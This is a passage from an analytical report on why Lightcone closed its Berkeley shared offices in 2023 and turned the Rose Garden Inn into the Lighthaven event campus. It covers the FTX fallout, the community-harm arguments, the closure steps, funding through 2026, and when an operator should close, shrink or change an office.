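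Abandoned ideas are harder to assess, because dropping a bad project is one of the best results of talking with a colleague. An outside researcher could read short descriptions of the dropped projects and say which deserved more time. Some ideas never become projects. In 2022 Oliver Habryka thought that people in his community struggled even to consider some of the plans he found most promising, such as slowing down AI development. The interviewer could therefore ask residents what they would work on if nobody in the building would find out.

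Careers change too slowly for a yearly review to capture. Rose estimated that people often took two to four years to go from first hearing about effective altruism to doing work the advisers would notice. The operator should ask former residents about their jobs three years after they arrive, and ask the people who lost the lottery the same question.

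## Closing an office or changing its form: from the Lightcone Offices to Lighthaven

Lightcone closed its offices while about 100 people still had standing access. Its leaders doubted the value of the community the offices helped grow, and they disliked the demands of running a shared office. Another operator might have only one of these reasons to close.

### From a trial to a closure

The offices began in August 2021 as a trial with no end date. For about a year Lightcone looked for a permanent home, and it often wanted to be able to leave within two months. Lightcone Infrastructure's account from about 2024 describes programmes it ran alongside the office. In December 2021 it brought about 60 students to Berkeley for Icecone, a two-week introduction to AI alignment. It also founded a machine learning bootcamp with Redwood Research.

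Lightcone intended to move the office to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel. During 2022 the charity that then housed Lightcone discussed the hotel's purchase with the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Lightcone completed the purchase around 4 November 2022, using a loan from Jaan Tallinn. FTX filed for bankruptcy a week later.

FTX mattered to Lightcone for more than its money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the most prominent donors in effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Oliver Habryka thought that FTX's failure was unusually large for the community but not very unusual in kind. He saw the same poor relationship to honesty and the same willingness to pursue aggressive plans because the expected results seemed good elsewhere in the community. He had written a long list of worries about the community in October 2022,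 before the collapse, so FTX strengthened doubts he already had.

The collapse also left Lightcone short of money. In mid-2023 it described its funding as quite tight and sought $3 million to $6 million for the following year. Neither Habryka nor Ben Pace gave the shortage as a reason for the closure, but it would have made an office costing $1.4 million a year harder to keep.

On 26 January 2023, Pace told residents that the office's last day would be Friday 24 March. Lightcone had also dropped its plan to move the office to the hotel, because Habryka wanted a clean break while the team reconsidered what to build and for whom.

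### Was the community worth growing?

Habryka had assumed that people in AI alignment and effective altruism were roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, so helping them do more was valuable. By early 2023 he thought there was a serious chance that helping them did harm. He believed ideas from this community had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that warnings about advanced AI had mostly made people more eager to build it. He also guessed that safety researchers' work on training models with human feedback had made AI easier to sell and so attracted investment.

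If he was right, an office could do harm even if most of its residents did good work. Suppose 80 of 100 residents each do 1 unit of good a year, while the other 20 speed up dangerous AI and each do 5 units of harm. Together, the 100 residents do a net 20 units of harm (80 − 100), so an office that makes everyone 10% more productive adds 2 units of harm. If the operator could recognise and refuse half of the harmful group, the remaining residents would do a net 30 units of good (80 − 50), and the same 10% increase would add 3 units of good.

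Habryka objected to helping people "pretty indiscriminately", so choosing residents more carefully would partly address his objection. But Lightcone's own programmes show how hard it is to sort people in advance. Lightcone knew of several bootcamp participants who later worked on making AI more capable. Others took safety jobs at AI companies, some of which Lightcone considered safety work in name only. The same bootcamp inspired ARENA, which now trains safety researchers at LISA. Many students from Lightcone's Icecone programme went on to organizations such as the UK's AI Safety Institute and Open Philanthropy. Lightcone gave no counts for either programme, so we can't tell which outcome was more common.

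The office probably did less harm than Habryka feared. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all existed before it opened, and most residents would probably have done similar work elsewhere. By the same reasoning, it also did less good than its supporters hoped. Habryka also questioned his own motives. He felt alienated as the people around him became more professional, and he noted that people in that position often invent elaborate reasons for preferring the past.

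This doubt applies to every office meant to help a field grow. Even operators who disagree with Habryka should be able to say which work they want more of and which they would refuse to house.

### Was the office a poor way to help?

Pace shared many of Habryka's worries about the community, but he also thought a shared office was a weak format, because its operator mostly promises to provide a basic resource and then stay out of people's way. That left him little room to experiment if he wanted residents to argue more carefully or start more projects. He would have preferred something like a continuous festival, with workshops and retreats for different audiences and perhaps a small office for independent alignment researchers.

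Any operator that gives people open-ended access will have this problem. Fixed terms make changes easier. Constellation, for example, can redesign its fellowships and Founders Residency between cohorts, but it can't as easily change the terms for organizations that have settled there.

His complaint about divided attention was more specific to Lightcone, which was running an office while renovating a hotel. Pace thought he should ideally spend about half of each week in the office to understand its culture and notice problems. LISA has only one site, so its staff don't have to travel between sites, but somebody still has to give the office that much attention.

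The shortage of new projects that Pace reported is harder to interpret, because the offices lasted less than 20 months. New neighbours at Jussieu took longer than that to start publishing more together. AI safety projects probably move faster, but Pace may still have judged too early.

Pace's standards were also unusually high. He hoped residents would believe they could help one another become people who changed history. He looked for songs, stories and in-jokes about the place as signs that they cared about it, and soon concluded that nobody would commit that fully. A researcher who got useful advice on an experiment but had no deeper commitment to the place would have disappointed him, but providing that researcher with a desk may still have been worthwhile.

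Lightcone Infrastructure later said that mixing newcomers with established researchers was also difficult. When it ran programmes, the established researchers felt overwhelmed by new faces. Some young people also idolised them, which must have made honest disagreement harder.

The table lists each problem with something an operator could try before closing. The remedies are suggestions, and Lightcone didn't test most of them.

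| Problem | Offices likely to share it | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Residents' work may do more harm than good | Any office meant to help a field grow | Refuse specific kinds of work, and review the list each year |
| The terms are hard to change | Offices with open-ended access | Give access for six or 12 months at a time |
| Two sites divide the leaders' attention | Operators with another large project | Appoint a manager with real authority, or find a new operator |
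| Few new partnerships form | Probably most offices in their first two years | Make chosen introductions, then count again |
| Newcomers overwhelm established residents | Hubs that run programmes among the desks | Put programmes in separate rooms and share one meal a day |

Other operators' choices are some evidence against Pace's view of the form. Lightcone Infrastructure says that Constellation adopted much of Lightcone's approach, including its access software and some event descriptions, and that Lightcone designed many of Constellation's offices in the first year. It also says that FAR Labs used a very similar model. Both have outlasted the original office. Their survival shows only that other people were willing to run and fund such places, but it does make the form less likely to have been unworkable.

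### How Lightcone closed the office

Pace interviewed 13 individuals and the leaders of the three organizations that had their main office there: FAR AI, AI Impacts and the start-up Encultured. He asked how a closure would affect them and how Lightcone could make it easier. From their answers he judged that eight weeks would let MATS mentorships continue without disruption and give the organizations time to make new plans. He invited anyone who would still have difficulty to ask for help.

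The day after the announcement, the team came to lunch at the office to answer questions. They set up one Slack channel to discuss the reasons and another for future plans, and circulated an anonymous feedback form. Pace offered to introduce residents to his contact at WeWork so that they could take over their own rooms, which cost between $1,000 and $6,000 a month. Lightcone also ran two houses, separate from the office. It had already closed one, and it kept the other open for a few more months, so people living there didn't have to lose their home and desk at the same time.

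FAR AI and AI Impacts soon shared a building again, at FAR Labs. FAR AI opened that office in the month the Lightcone Offices closed, probably partly because it needed new office space itself.

Lightcone handled the practical side well, but it seems to have held the interviews too late to influence the decision. Another operator could follow most of Lightcone's steps in a better order:

1. Before deciding, ask the leaders of member organizations and a random sample of other residents what they would lose. Ask too whether a smaller office, a weekly working day or a new operator would meet their needs.
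2. List the fellowships, mentorships and events that already have end dates, and choose a last day that disrupts as few of them as possible.
3. Tell staff and anchor organizations first, then everyone else within a day. Give the last day, the reasons and the name of someone who can help.
4. Help people find other desks, beginning with independent researchers, who have no employer to do it for them. If the landlord agrees, let organizations take over their rooms.
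5. Answer questions in person that week, and accept anonymous ones.
6. Refund unused fees, delete personal data that the office no longer needs, and leave residents a way to stay in touch.
7. A year later, ask them where they work, which partnerships continued and what they miss.

Two months' notice is enough time to rent flexible desks, since Lightcone opened its own office at WeWork in three weeks. It is short for an organization that needs a lease or a secure room. A hub with 25 organizations should give them about six months, partly because they will compete for the same few buildings. The operator needs enough money in reserve to keep the office running until the last day.

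The follow-up in step seven could also provide evidence that is hard to get while an office is open. Researchers could count the new partnerships that former residents formed with one another in the year before the closure and in the year after. A steep fall would suggest that people had been meeting their partners through the office. In Lightcone's case, the loss of FTX's money and the boom in AI after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would have complicated the comparison, so asking people how each partnership began would have helped.

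### What Lighthaven does instead

Lightcone turned the Rose Garden Inn into Lighthaven, a campus of seven renovated buildings on Telegraph Avenue. Lightcone rents the site by the day to many kinds of customers, and *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings* offers lower prices to projects that Lightcone thinks are good for the world. Lighthaven is close to the festival with a small office that Pace had described, though paying customers organize most of what happens there.

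At first Lightcone expected the number of people working at Lighthaven every day to grow until the campus became the centre of a busy community. Habryka later expected the group of 10 to 20 permanent residents to grow very slowly. Around 2024, they included the alignment researcher John Wentworth and two founders of a biotechnology start-up. Habryka felt good about supporting everyone in this group, but said he would feel conflicted at best about supporting everyone Lightcone had supported before.

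Lighthaven's separate buildings help it mix newcomers and established researchers. A training programme can use one building while residents work quietly in another, and the two groups meet in the courtyard. Lightcone Infrastructure thinks this works better than one large floor with a shared kitchen, where programmes disturb everyone, or several floors, where people rarely run into each other. The coworking study gives this view some support, since it found that common areas helped start-ups learn from neighbours further away. Few operators can buy a hotel, but many could use a shared kitchen to separate trainees from residents.

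A reader of the closure announcement later asked why Lightcone was prioritising what looked like a more lavish version of an office it had thought might be harmful. Habryka pointed to Lighthaven's prices and programmes, and called it more curated and less insular. A colleague added that the team had never stopped believing in places to meet in person, but had regretted investing in that particular community.

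Lightcone is "more curated" in choosing its few residents and "less insular" in holding large events, which bring in people it would never have given a desk. Some of these events are open to anyone. *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday*, a notice on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular in this community, invited people to Lighthaven on 10 June 2026 without booking, paying or knowing anything about the blog. The campus has also hosted an event where Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, spoke, although Habryka describes Lightcone as relatively adversarial towards the AI companies. At least one critic objected that Lightcone was giving a platform to people whose work endangers the world.

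Letting outsiders in doesn't guarantee that they will change anyone's mind. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) describes going to an event at Lighthaven with a friend for what they called "anthropology" and seeing people enjoying "the world they have created for themselves". Her hostile account of one evening is weak evidence about the venue as a whole, but it shows that an outsider can get in easily and still feel that the place belongs to somebody else. Lightcone could test Habryka's claim by counting how many speakers each year had never been to the campus before, and how many of them disagreed with their hosts.

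The change to Lighthaven also had a drawback, because most of the people who had relied on the old office for a daily desk needed to find one elsewhere. A weekend conference doesn't replace months of working near the same people. Residential programmes come closer, but participants leave when they end. The change did little harm to the field partly because Constellation and FAR Labs were nearby. In a city with no other hub, replacing desks with events would leave a larger gap.

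### Lighthaven in 2025 and 2026

By about 2024, Lighthaven had hosted three MATS cohorts with a total of more than 100 researchers, and was filling about 45% of its capacity. Habryka called 2025 its busiest year so far. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* reports more than 35 programmes and large events, with thousands of attendees, in roughly the year before the fundraiser.

Outside organizations put on almost all of these events. Lightcone itself organized two in 2025. One was LessOnline, a conference for bloggers and their readers, which drew over 600 people. The 360 who filled in a feedback form gave the venue an average score of 9.1 out of 10, which suggests that it is very pleasant but doesn't show that it changed anyone's work. LessOnline barely broke even in 2024. In 2025 it made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 and took about half as much of the core team's effort, so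 repeated events seem to get easier to run.

Inkhaven was closer to a residency. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to spend the month at Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of the 748 posts that appeared on LessWrong that month and 11 of the 20 that readers rated highest. About 5.2% of their posts reached the top 20, compared with 1.7% of posts by everyone else. The campus can't explain all of this difference, because Lightcone had gathered people who already wrote well and some readers may have voted for friends. The daily deadline could also have worked online. But the posts gave Lightcone an output to measure, which its office had lacked.

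Much of this activity isn't AI safety research. LessOnline is about blogging, and Manifest, a conference that has used the campus, is about prediction markets. A funder who wants to help safety researchers should look at which events its money would support, because an average for the whole campus would be of little use.

Lightcone Infrastructure survived after appealing for the $1.4 million it said it needed to stay open. By 25 August 2026, it had raised $1,458,355 through the donation website Every.org alone. Habryka's account on Manifund lists another $145,000 in gifts to Lightcone from around the end of 2025, bringing the total to about $1.6 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to add 12.5%, which would be about $200,000 if it applied to all of this money.

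The resulting total of about $1.8 million is still less than the $2 million Lightcone wanted for normal operations and well below its $3 million goal. Gifts through other routes could close some of the gap. Donations through Every.org had almost stopped by the summer, and only $1,200 arrived between 7 June and 25 August. Lightcone had planned to cover a shortfall by mortgaging a property it owns next to the campus.

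Lighthaven was still hosting events in September 2026, when Thornton published her account. Lightcone will probably have to appeal for donations again, since its other projects bring in little revenue and it owes interest on the campus every year. Anyone booking Lighthaven for a 2027 programme may want to ask what would happen to their deposit if Lightcone sold the campus.

### When to close, shrink or change an office

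An operator should respond differently to an office that does harm than to one that does good but costs too much. Cutting desks may be enough to fix a useful office that is half empty, but it would only reduce the harm from a harmful one.

| What the operator sees | Likely response | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| It no longer wants more of the work that most residents do | Close, or admit different people | Whether someone who disagrees can find a mistake in its reasoning |
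| Most residents say they would lose little if it closed | Close | Whether newcomers and independent researchers agree |
| More than half the desks stay empty for six months | Shrink | Whether a large tenant has just left or a programme has just ended |
| Talks are full but desks are not | Change to events or a weekly working day | Whether the few regular users have anywhere else to go |
| Residents value the office but its leaders want to do something else | Hand it to another operator | Whether the new operator has money and staff |
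| It can no longer pay for both the notice period and another year | Start closing now | Whether any funder will commit in writing |

A quiet August, a first year without joint papers or the loss of one funder isn't enough reason to close.

Changing an office's form doesn't always save money. Suppose an office has 60 desks that cost $930 a month each, about what the Lightcone Offices would have cost per person on a long lease. On an ordinary day 22 people come, but 70 come to its Thursday talks. The operator could keep 30 desks and hire a venue for the other 40 people on four Thursdays a month. Giving up 30 desks saves $27,900 a month. At $100 per person per day, the bottom of Lighthaven's usual range, the venue costs $16,000, so the operator saves $11,900 a month. At $250 it costs $40,000, so the operator loses $12,100 a month. The change saves money only if the venue costs less than about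 $174 per person per day.

Leaders who are simply tired of running an office should look for a successor before giving up the lease. A tenant may be willing to take over, as FAR AI might have been in early 2023. A transfer could keep residents at their desks and save the cost of fitting out another building.
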